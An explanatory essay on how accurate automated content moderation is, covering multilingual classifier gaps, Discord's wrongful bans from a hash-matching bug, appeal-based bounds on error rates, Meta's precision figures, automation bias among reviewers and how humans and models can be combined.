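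Newer models cover many more languages, but it isn't clear how well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two recent safety models, one for 17 languages and one for 119. Much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. Translated examples are unlikely to include a Tamil caste slur or the latest Kenyan slang, so a model can officially support a language and still miss much of the abuse in it.

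Language models may also be too lenient in these languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) studied models that grade text in 23 languages and found that they gave higher marks in languages with less training data. With one pass mark for every language, pass rates differed by as much as 43 percentage points. On safety questions the gap was about 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 33 for Qwen3-32B. The models were not moderating social media posts, but a platform that used them with a single worldwide threshold could have the same problem and leave up more abuse in Hindi than in English. Arabic speakers, by contrast, have mostly complained that Facebook removes too much.

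### Stale models

A classifier also gets less accurate as language and events change. *HALTT* (2026) cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after the ones they were trained on. Ordinary changes in slang explain some of this. Sheng, a variety of Kiswahili popular with young adults, gains new words so often that researchers struggle to keep their data current.

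Users also change their language to get past the software. They write "unalive" when they mean suicide, or post a watermelon emoji to refer to Palestine. In 2021 some Arabic speakers went back to an ancient way of writing the letters without dots, which Facebook's software couldn't read.

A classifier needs new labels from reviewers to keep up with such changes. In the example above, a reviewer who checks everything the classifier catches produces 18,900 new labels, and about half of them mark the item as innocent. If the company switches to a high threshold with no reviewer, those labels stop. The company can still learn from appeals and user reports, but few users appeal, and it has no systematic way to find the 5,000 violations that its software missed. The classifier then keeps making the same mistakes, and the company has little evidence that anything is wrong.

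This damage takes time to build up. Most of Facebook's reviewers were working again by August 2020, so that year's figures probably show little of it. A company that cut human review permanently would see more of it each year, unless it paid for labels some other way.

Language models are easier to update because they follow a written policy, but somebody still has to notice a new code word and work out what it means. The models' knowledge also dates from their training. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 large language models on hate speech in two scenarios of changing language, and warned that static benchmarks can hide this weakness. A model may do well on a test set from 2020 and still misread what people post today. *HALTT* cites 2025 research in which models trained on long runs of historical text struggled with changing norms and with discriminatory language specific to its time.

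### Faults that nobody stops

In July 2026 Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, admitted it had wrongly banned about 8,200 users since May. They had posted harmless pictures, including chessboards, game textures and screenshots of game inventories, according to PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026). GMX reported that Stanislav Vishnevskiy, the company's chief technology officer, said about 200 of the bans came over a single weekend and involved grid-like images, and the other 8,000 or so involved other harmless images.

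Discord said that its system flags images by matching them against known harmful material. This catches similar images as well as identical ones. The usual technique is perceptual hashing, as PetaPixel explains. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on how bright it is next to its neighbours. An edited copy of a banned picture will often still match, but so may an unrelated picture with a similar pattern of light and dark. Pictures of chessboards may be especially prone to this because of their light and dark squares.

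Discord knew that such false matches would happen, so it designed the system to block further uploads by the user until a member of staff had looked at the image. Because of a bug, the system banned the account instead. Reviewers still correctly cleared accounts, but the same bug kept those accounts from being restored automatically, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585*.

While a human reviewer who misunderstands a rule affects only the items in one queue, a software fault can repeat the same mistake on every account it touches until someone stops it. How long that takes depends partly on how visible the damage is. In March 2020, a bug in Facebook's spam filter blocked so many posts that users complained at once. WITNESS (2020) found several examples in half an hour, including fundraisers for bar workers and an article about domestic abuse, and Facebook fixed the fault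 quickly. Discord's bug banned perhaps 100 to 200 accounts a day, few enough that the company didn't notice for about two months.

Software faults are easier to undo in bulk than human errors. Once Discord had found the bug, it could identify the affected accounts and lift all the bans. A company whose reviewers had made 8,000 separate misjudgements would have to look at every case again.

A newer image model could probably tell a chessboard from abuse material, and would have spared many of these users a false match. But it would not have fixed the bug, which was in the software that carried out the decisions. To catch that kind of fault, someone has to check what happens to an account after the decision. Discord conceded that it "should have caught this sooner" and says it is changing its safeguards so that its system can't ban people this way again.

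## How can anyone tell how often automated removals are wrong?

Discord could count its wrongful bans because a single bug had caused them. Most mistakes by moderation software are harder to find. A platform may record the same score and reason for a satirist's post as for an extremist's, so someone has to review the removed posts. Companies do this when users appeal, and also by having people label a random sample of removals. The two methods give very different error rates.

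### What appeals can show

In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos and restored about 161,000. The restored videos were 50% of the removals that owners appealed but only 1.4% of all removals. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* (2020) reported that the vast majority of the removed videos had broken the rules. The appeal figures can't show whether that is true, because they don't cover the 11.1 million removals that nobody contested.

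| If this share of uncontested removals was wrong | Total wrongful removals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161,000 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.3 million | 11% |
| 50%, as among appeals | 5.7 million | 50% |

The 1.4% is therefore a minimum, though a slightly rough one, because a few of the reinstatements were for first-quarter removals. If 14,000 reinstatements, about a month's worth, were for those earlier removals, the minimum would fall to 1.3%.

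The 50% reinstatement rate is harder to interpret. In the last quarter of 2019 YouTube's rate was 22%, close to Reddit's 19.2% and Facebook's 24.2%. Tubefilter reported that Matt Koval, YouTube's liaison with creators, argued that a very high rate would suggest YouTube made a lot of errors, while a much lower one would suggest it never corrected them. Even a change in the rate is ambiguous, because a company can lower it by making better removals or by rejecting more valid appeals.

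### Who appeals and who doesn't

People who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal. Spam accounted for 3.2 million of the videos YouTube removed that quarter, according to Axios, and a spammer can upload again instead of appealing. If most appeals come from people who believe they did nothing wrong, the error rate among all removals is lower than 50%, perhaps much lower.

But some people whose videos were wrongly removed don't appeal either. They may not understand the notice, or may doubt that anyone will read their appeal. Some have lost very little, since 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube didn't give strikes for most unreviewed removals, which protected creators but probably also took away one of their main reasons to appeal.

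Other people can't appeal at all. YouTube accepts no appeals against removals on privacy grounds. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), Facebook could not always offer appeals after its reviewers went home in 2020, and until early 2022 it left users who only registered disagreement out of its appeal figures. It then began to count those complaints if they led to another review, which still excludes many spam cases. A drop in appeals may therefore mean only that fewer people could appeal.

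### Using appeals as a test

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, argue in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that appeals can still be useful if nobody treats them as an estimate of how often removals are wrong. The paper is purely theoretical, and its main idea is that a company's own reversals can prove that it missed an accuracy target.

Take a defined group of automated removals, such as those for hate speech in one language in one quarter. Let *D* be the number of removals, *R* the number that the company reversed on appeal, and *F* the true number of wrongful removals, which nobody knows. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, *F* must be at least as large as *R*. Some reversals don't, because a company may restore a post out of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence. If ε is the share of such reversals, then

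*F* ≥ (1 − ε)*R*.

Now suppose the company had promised in advance that no more than a share *b* of these removals would be wrong. It has broken that promise if

(1 − ε)*R* / *D* > *b*.

In the paper's example, a company sets a limit of 3% on wrongful removals, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It exceeded the limit unless ε, the share of reversals that were not real corrections, was above 36.2%. That is persuasive even without an exact value for ε. The company also doesn't have to wait for every appeal, because the first 30,000 reversals use up the limit if they are all real corrections.

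The minimum error rate is valid even though only some users appeal. If half of YouTube's successful appellants had not appealed, the minimum would have been 0.7% rather than 1.4%, which is less informative but still true. Wrongly rejected appeals also lower the minimum without making it false. Such rejections seem to be common. Agarwal and colleagues cite European Commission figures showing that independent dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, though only a small, self-selected group of users takes a dispute that far.

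The test depends on several assumptions that a company could get wrong. The company must count each reversal only once, and only if the removal was in the group. The appeal reviewer must see the same evidence as the software and apply the same version of the rule just as strictly. The company must set its target before it sees the results. Even the basic count can be unreliable. Because of a bug, Google had to correct its count of YouTube reinstatements for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483, a 15% drop.

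YouTube published no target for 2020. If it had promised 99% precision, it would have failed the test unless more than 29% of the reinstatements were not genuine corrections or belonged to earlier removals. It would have passed if it had promised 98%, but passing shows only that the appeals did not reveal a breach. If users can appeal just 2% of removals and a company allows itself 3% errors, it can't fail, however bad its software is.

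The same reasoning works for violations that the software missed. If a company removes a million posts and later confirms, after users' reports, that it had wrongly left up another 140,000, its recall can't be above 87.7%, even if every removal was correct. If the count leaves out any removals, such as those by other systems, this ceiling will be too low.

A company can't detect worsening moderation by auditing a sample of removals, calculating the highest plausible number of wrongful ones, and raising an alarm if reversals exceed that limit. Reversals can't exceed the true number of mistakes, so the alarm can be triggered only if the audit or one of the assumptions is wrong. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, the limit rises too, and reversals still don't exceed it.

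Agarwal and colleagues did not test any of this on real data, so it isn't clear how often the method would catch anything. There are enough reversals to work with. They cite the Commission's count of about 165 million contested decisions in two years under the EU's Digital Services Act, of which platforms overturned about 30%. But the law doesn't require a company to promise a level of accuracy in advance, so there is usually no *b* to compare these reversals with. They also acknowledge that a company could pass more easily by granting fewer appeals.

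### Meta's precision figures

To estimate the error rate rather than a minimum, a company needs to take a random sample of everything it removed. Meta began publishing such an estimate in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Meta reported that by the end of June 2026 precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Instagram's share of wrong removals therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8%.

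For the 2025 result, Meta reported that roughly one removal in ten was a mistake and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both figures can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items users posted.

The 0.1% figure measures how likely users are to lose any given post by mistake. It is a poor measure of how accurate the removals are, because a platform that removed 0.09% of posts, all of them wrongly, could make the same claim. Anyone deciding whether a person should check removals needs to know what share of them are wrong, since those are the ones the checker would have to reverse.

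The number of mistakes is large either way. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article on the conservative news site The Post Millennial. That is more than 570,000 a day. Together with the precision figures, these counts imply at least 490 million removals in three months. At that volume, Meta would still make around 43 million mistakes a quarter at the improved precision of mid-2026.

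These averages also hide differences between rules. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose, using invented figures, that it removes 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 8 million incitement posts with 60% precision. Overall precision is 94%, although two in five of the incitement removals are wrong. To total its mistakes correctly, Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation for which it has enough samples, but its *Cross-Policy Data* presents precision as an aggregate across policies. The measure also covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025), and combines decisions by software and by people.

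Earlier in 2025, Meta had published only relative improvements. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. A company can do that by removing fewer posts, without becoming more accurate, and Meta had relaxed some of its rules that January. The precision figures are more informative because removing fewer posts doesn't automatically raise them.

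A quarterly average can still hide a brief surge in wrongful removals. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled their number for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls "a very brief period". The company didn't give dates or a count. If the rate was otherwise the same as in the previous quarter, the bug caused at least 570,000 extra wrongful removals a day. Three such days would add only about 3% to the quarter's total and lower precision by a fraction of a percentage point.

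### When AI labels the sample

All these figures depend on whoever labels the sample. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In the following quarter, Instagram's figure for nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% for the same reason, so users may not have seen any more nudity.

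Replacing people with a language model could change the figures just as much. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next enforcement report showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. The models may well have closed those gaps, but if models also labelled part of the sample, some of the fall could come from the new labels. Measured prevalence of graphic violence, however, rose on both platforms, which Meta attributed to world events.

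Meta hasn't announced that it will use AI to label the sample for precision. If it did, the danger would be greatest where the labelling model makes the same mistakes as the removal model. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly because it mistakes reclaimed slurs for abuse. If the labelling model repeats 80 of those mistakes, it finds only the other 20, and the company reports 98% precision when the true figure is 90%.

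Appeals won't reveal wrongful removals if a similar model decides them, because it will make the same mistakes and reject most of the valid appeals. Agarwal and colleagues call these "shared blind spots" and warn that their own test would then fail silently. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the shared mistakes. Published margins of error usually cover only random sampling error. YouTube, for example, acknowledges that the confidence intervals for its prevalence measure don't account for the quality of its raters.

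Human labellers also share blind spots. The people who review posts, decide appeals and label samples at one company all learn the same rulebook, so if it is wrong, none of them will record a mistake. Dobi and colleagues found at Pinterest that models are also much cheaper than human labellers. Cheaper labels could let a company publish figures for small languages, where it now has too few samples.

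People can correct a model's labels if they check enough of them. Rearranging the earlier formula for measured prevalence gives the true figure, where *m* is the measured one, *r* the model's recall and *f* its false-positive rate:

θ = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the earlier example, the model measured 0.19% when the true figure was 0.10%. If its false-positive rate had been 0.15% rather than 0.1%, the same measurement would have meant a true figure of less than 0.05%. People would have to label tens of thousands of harmless items to tell those two rates apart, because the model would mislabel only 10 or 15 in every 10,000. They would have to repeat this whenever the model or the rules changed. Machine labelling therefore reduces the need for human judgement much less than one might expect from the cost per label.

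### What an independent audit would need

In 2018 and 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, gave a group of academics confidential details of how it sampled and labelled posts so that they could assess whether its metrics were accurate and meaningful, as described in Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Two months after that report, Facebook discovered that its systems had been miscounting its enforcement actions, and it had to correct three quarterly sets of figures for removals, appeals and restored posts. A review of methods like the one the academics carried out is unlikely to catch errors in the logs.

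A later assessment, by the accountancy firm EY, was closer to a financial audit. It covered Meta's internal controls and its calculation of the metrics for the last quarter of 2021, which are the subject of Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). That is useful, but a company can count its labels correctly even when the labels themselves are wrong. Both assessments also came years before Meta published any precision figures.

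To check accuracy, an auditor would need people to judge a sample of the removed posts again. The auditor, rather than the platform, should draw that sample from a complete log of removals that shows which ones no person had reviewed. The people judging the posts would need to be fluent in the language and see the surrounding conversation. Mixing in posts that the platform had left up would stop them from assuming that every post was a violation. Some material, such as child abuse imagery, could not leave the platform's secure systems, so the auditors would have to examine it there.

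A large company could afford to measure how often its automated removals are wrong. If about 90% of removals are correct, an auditor needs to check around 860 removed posts to measure that share to within two percentage points. Doing this for ten rules in each of twenty languages would take 172,000 posts. If two labellers each spent a minute on every post, the work would take about 5,700 hours, or three people for a year. Finding qualified people in every language would probably be harder than paying them.

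Outsiders can check random samples of posts that remain visible. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes how professional fact-checkers labelled random samples from six platforms, weighted by how many people saw each post. Nobody outside a platform can do the same for removals, because they can no longer see the posts. The European Union's public database of moderation decisions contains the stated reasons but not the posts.

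### The request to keep the evidence

Civil-society groups anticipated this problem. On 22 April 2020, 75 organisations and researchers wrote to nine social media and content-sharing companies, asking them to preserve the posts and accounts they were removing during the pandemic, along with a record of which removals no person had reviewed and whether users had tried to appeal. The letter, available from the Association for Progressive Communications (2020), also asked for transparency reports on COVID-19 removals and for researchers and journalists to have access to the data later, with privacy safeguards.

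The signatories had different reasons. The Committee to Protect Journalists wanted to know how often automated systems blocked news stories (*CPJ, partners call on social media and content sharing platforms*). WITNESS (2020) worried that companies would adopt automation for everyday use because it had worked "well enough during a crisis", and wanted someone to review the removals once the emergency was over.

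The letter seems to have had very little effect. No company appears to have publicly committed to all four requests. Later that year, Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) found that platforms were not archiving removed material in a form that investigators and researchers could use. A year after the letter, one of its signers, New America's Open Technology Institute, reported in *A Year Into the Pandemic, We Still Don't Know* (2021) that only TikTok and Twitter had included data on COVID-19 misinformation in their transparency reports. Facebook had published some numbers, but in scattered blog posts that it kept updating.

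Facebook kept at least some of what it removed. After it regained reviewers in September 2020, it found that some posts it had removed that spring as graphic violence were really about suicide and self-injury, and Meta later revised its figures for Facebook and Instagram. Mislabelling therefore explains some of the apparent collapse in self-injury enforcement, though the company didn't say how much. An auditor could still measure how often that spring's automated removals were wrong if the platforms have kept the posts and a record of which ones nobody reviewed.

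## Are human reviewers still more accurate than the newest AI systems?

Meta says that its newest models make fewer mistakes on average than its reviewers. A published comparison of models with professional reviewers found that the reviewers were more accurate, but it tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The answer also depends on the rule, the language and how long the reviewer has to decide. Even where people are more accurate, having a person check a machine's decision doesn't always improve it.

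### Meta's claims

In May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that language models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", but did not name the areas. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that, in Meta's tests since March, the models had made 13% fewer errors than humans and caught 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which Meta gave the same two figures as averages from its "latest tests".

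Both figures compare the model with human reviewers. The reviewer in the earlier example, who checks 18,900 flagged items, correctly removes 8,100 of them and wrongly removes 990. A model with 13% fewer wrongful removals and 10% more violations caught would remove 8,910 correctly and 861 wrongly, raising precision modestly from 89% to 91%, and nobody would have to read the 18,900 items. The model would also reduce both kinds of error at once, which a company can't do by moving a threshold. This assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals. If Meta also counts missed violations as mistakes, the two figures overlap.

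Meta (2026) reports a larger gain for adult sexual solicitation, meaning posts that offer or ask for sex. It says that in early tests its new system caught twice as much of this content as its review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. For example, if one in ten of the teams' removals were wrong, fewer than one in 25 of the system's would be. Some of the extra detections may come from wider coverage rather than better judgement, because review teams see only what software or users send them, while a model can scan everything.

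| Meta's claim | What it compares | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations caught | New systems and human reviewers, on average | Categories, languages, sample size, who set the right answer |
| Twice the adult solicitation caught, mistakes down over 60% | New system and review teams, in early tests | Whether both saw the same posts, languages, sample size, who set the right answer |
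| 5,000 scam attempts stopped per day | New system and what existing teams had caught | How many legitimate messages or accounts it blocked |
| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities down over 80% | Reports before and after | How many fan or parody accounts it removed |

What the 13% figure means depends on who set the right answers. Meta says that before it deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If these reviewers also set the right answers here, the tests measured how often the model and ordinary reviewers agreed with experts. That would be a sensible test, but no model could score higher than the experts, because their decisions would be correct by definition.

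An average can also hide worse performance in one category, as Meta's overall precision figures can. In an invented example, reviewers make 900 mistakes on scams and 100 on hate speech, while a model makes 720 on scams and 150 on hate speech. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on hate speech.

Something like this could reconcile Meta's figures with what its employees told the *Guardian*. According to Dupré, they complained that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. News stories about individual users are weaker evidence against the new models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that when the *New York Times* raised five wrongly banned accounts with Meta, a spokesman replied that older tools had banned all five.

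The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research in October on how companies should use large language models. The board, which rules on some of Meta's moderation decisions, could ask the company for results broken down by category and language.

### Why a model might do better

Reviewers work in conditions that cause mistakes. The moderators Elswah and colleagues studied had to judge 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks. They also have to remember rules that change often, while a language model can be given the current policy every time it judges a post.

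Software can also combine evidence that a reviewer would probably overlook. Meta describes an account where someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looks harmless to a reviewer, but the system treated the combination as a sign that the account had been stolen. In another test, the system identified a fake shop from its use of a real sporting-goods logo, very low prices and suspicious web address.

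A model may even be more accurate than the people whose decisions it learned from. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. Training a model on many reviewers' decisions can similarly reduce the effect of individual mistakes. Meta's training material included its reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Those should be better examples than first decisions because they come from a second look at the post. But the model will also learn any mistake that most reviewers make.

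### Published tests

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The researchers work at Zefr, a company that checks videos for advertisers, and the task was to find content that some advertisers avoid. Each model got the video or still frames from it, along with the title, description and a transcript, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the video featured alcohol. None of the models had been trained for the task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1 and are low if either is low.

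| | Reviewers | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, alcohol and tobacco (F1) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Death, injury and military conflict (F1) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Children's content (F1) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Overall precision | 98% | 84% | 94% |
| Overall recall | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| Cost for all the videos | $974 | $56 | $419 |

Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than the human reviewers did, but it raised many more false alarms. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 safe videos, while the reviewers wrongly flagged fewer than 20. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged videos less readily and missed over a third of those showing death, injury or conflict. A cheaper version of Gemini matched the best overall F1 score, 0.91, for $28, or about two cents a video.

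The models tended to react to single words. All of them classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a video called "grass dealer", which was about a lawn-care company. Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse outside English, but didn't give scores for each language.

The study probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy. It treated their own labels as the correct answers, except where a senior colleague corrected them after checking a sample. Someone checking an existing decision is more likely to agree with it than someone judging the video from scratch. If a reviewer made a mistake that nobody corrected, a model that got the video right would be marked wrong. The senior colleague caught one such mistake, where every model had recognised a fictional serial killer and the reviewer had not.

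The models in the study are also old, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The seven-point gap between people and the best model tested may have closed. One reason to doubt this is that Gemini's score rose only from 0.90 to 0.91 between the two generations in the study.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on a harder problem. The researchers drew their tweets at random from a full day on Twitter, so only about 0.29% were hateful, whereas more than half of Zefr's videos were risky. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech only by wrongly flagging a great many other tweets. The models in the study did particularly badly in non-European languages, and did worse in English than in several other European languages.

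With violations this rare, low precision doesn't show that people are better. As in the example of 1,000,000 uploads, wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless posts produces more wrong flags than correct ones, and the same would be true of a person who read every tweet. Reviewers seem more precise partly because software has already filtered most of the harmless posts out of their queue. A fair test would give people and software the same queue. This study doesn't allow that comparison because its standard was the majority view of three trained native speakers, which left no separate group of moderators to score.

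Accuracy also depends on the model. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several small language models as moderators and found F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.86. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to flag everything, while OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of the harmful content. A version of Llama with extra training in step-by-step reasoning flagged more selectively, and its confidence better predicted whether it was right. That helps companies that want to send only uncertain cases to human reviewers.

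### How much reviewers disagree

People often disagree about whether a post breaks a rule, even with training and time to think. The Twitter researchers measured agreement among their annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. When annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive but not hateful, and neutral, kappa ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish, with Portuguese at 0.38, English at 0.42 and German at 0.62. In one set of 423 tweets that at least one annotator labelled as hate speech, all three gave that label to only 103.

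Agreement also varies by rule. Kappa averaged 0.71 across the eight languages for adult content but 0.25 for scams, partly because scams are rare. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet, and a scam may be obvious only from the link or the account's behaviour. Meta's biggest reported gains are in adult solicitation and scams. These gains are more believable than similar ones for hate speech would be, because people mostly agree on what adult content is and software can check the links and account histories that expose a scam.

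If reviewers can't agree on the right answer, "13% fewer mistakes" may mean only that the model agrees more often with the people who chose the correct labels. A company could test this by having two groups of experts label the same posts and scoring the model against each set of labels. If the model's lead over reviewers is smaller than the difference between its two scores, the lead is weak evidence that the model is more accurate.

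### The harm to moderators

Besides accuracy, reviewers' mental health is a reason to automate. Former contract moderators in Kenya have described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental-health problems after watching extremely graphic and violent material for $1.50 an hour, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian article based on the *Guardian*'s reporting. Some have taken Meta to court. Meta says repetitive review of graphic content is among the jobs better suited to machines than people.

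A company could reasonably accept somewhat more mistakes from software than from human reviewers to spare people from watching killings all day. How many more depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Sparing reviewers justifies mistakenly deleting the thousandth copy of a beheading video, but not the only footage of a war crime.

Harm is also a stronger argument than cost where wages are this low. A reviewer paid $1.50 an hour earns 2.5 cents a minute, barely more than the cheapest Gemini model cost per video. The large saving that Levi and colleagues found came from replacing much better-paid reviewers.

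Automation doesn't entirely remove the harm to reviewers, because people must still label examples and judge difficult appeals. The remaining reviewers may see a more disturbing mix of material if software handles all the easy cases. But far fewer people would need to do the work, and a company could afford to give them shorter shifts and better care.

### When the reviewer agrees with the machine

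Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to under 50%.

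It is often reasonable for a reviewer to accept the machine's suggestion, especially if the machine is usually right and the reviewer has only 30 seconds. Doing so is most dangerous where a company sets a low threshold for flagging because it expects reviewers to catch the errors. In the example of 1,000,000 uploads, the classifier flagged 9,000 violations and 9,900 innocent items, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

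Suppose the reviewer accepts the machine's decision in half of all cases and judges the other half independently, with 90% accuracy. Half of the innocent items, 4,950, come down because the reviewer accepts the machine's decision. The reviewer wrongly removes a tenth of the rest, or 495. Wrongful removals therefore rise from 990 to 5,445, and precision falls from 89% to 61%.

| Share of verdicts accepted without judgement | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Violations left up | Precision |
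|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 990 | 1,900 | 89% |
| 10% | 8,190 | 1,881 | 1,810 | 81% |
| 50% | 8,550 | 5,445 | 1,450 | 61% |
| All | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |

A reviewer who defers to the automated system on just one item in ten makes almost twice as many wrongful removals as one who judges every item.

The company may not notice, because several of its figures would improve. The reviewer who defers half the time agrees with the machine on 74% of items rather than 48%, which could easily look like better software. Fewer violations stay up, so their prevalence falls slightly. If the company also trains its classifier on these decisions, the training data will label 5,445 items as violations when they broke no rules.

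Planting items with known answers is one way to detect automation bias. The Twitter researchers put four known examples of hate speech, scams or adult content into every batch of 2,500 tweets, and sent the whole batch back if an annotator missed one. A platform could plant innocent posts with a false machine flag and count how many its reviewers remove.

### Do people and machines do better together?

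*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that required a decision, which make up most of moderation, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise.

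Whether people and AI together were more accurate than either alone depended on which was better at the task to begin with. In one experiment on recognising birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to trust the AI, while those who were bad at it overruled good suggestions as well as bad ones.

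The fake-review experiment is the closer parallel to catching scams. If Meta's models are better than its reviewers at some task, having a reviewer confirm each removal could make the results worse. For example, if a model is correct on 95% of posts but a reviewer who is correct on 90% makes the final decision, 90% of the final decisions are correct.

But in nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, the person saw the AI's output and then decided. One better arrangement is for the model and the reviewer to judge each post separately, without seeing each other's answers, and for a second reviewer to decide the posts they disagree on. Suppose the same model and reviewer judge 1,000 posts this way. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 860 posts and are both wrong on five of those. The second reviewer, who is also right 90% of the time, gets 14 of the other 140 wrong. That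 makes 19 mistakes in total, compared with 50 for the model alone and 100 for the first reviewer alone.

The later Twitter study simulated a system in which software decides only which tweets moderators read and in what order. It assumed that three moderators would judge each tweet independently, each reviewing 100 tweets an hour. The researchers consider this pace, about 36 seconds per tweet, more generous than current practice. Enough review to prevent 80% of users' exposure to hate speech would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue in English and about $21 million a year in German. Covering all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue, which is affordable but not cheap. The simulation counted a hateful tweet as dealt with once it reached the moderators, so real results would depend on how often the moderators were right.

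Meta has also used extra review to reduce mistakes. It estimated that one to two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding large-scale spam. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by requiring several layers of review before some removals. It also raised its thresholds and switched off some faulty systems, so the effect of the extra layers alone is unknown.

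### What makes a second look useful

It matters most that reviewers judge posts independently of the software and of each other. A reviewer who sees "hate speech, 97%" above a post has already been told the likely answer. The platform can hide the score and, as in an audit, mix in posts that the software did not flag. Three independent reviewers with 90% accuracy would reduce the 990 wrongful removals in the example to about 280, but this would take more than twice as many judgements. The extra reviewers would not help with posts that all three misread in the same way, such as those containing slang that none of them knows.

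Reviewers also need enough time to use what they know. If reading the surrounding conversation takes two minutes and the company allows 30 seconds, the reviewer must rely mostly on the words and images that the software has already scored.

Human reviewers help most when they have information the software lacks, such as knowledge of the dialect or local politics, or the fact that the speaker belongs to the group a slur refers to. For stolen accounts, the software has the advantage, and a reviewer who disagrees with it is probably wrong unless they can also see the login and password changes it used.

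Finally, the reviewer must be able to overrule the machine. Discord's staff cleared users its software had wrongly flagged, but a bug kept the accounts banned. Company targets can also discourage reviewers from overruling the machine. If a company scores them on speed or on how often they agree with the expected answer, their safest choice is to accept the machine's decision. A company that wants independent judgement should check a sample of disagreements and give reviewers credit for the ones they got right.

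## Who answers for a removal that no person has reviewed?

When software bans an account and also rejects the appeal, the company is still responsible, but the user may never find anyone there who has looked at the case. A reviewer who can overrule the software helps only the users whose cases reach a reviewer. Accountability for such a decision means that the user learns what the company removed and why, can give their side, and has the appeal heard by someone who can reverse the decision. It also means that people outside the company can show that it made a mistake and get it to fix the cause.

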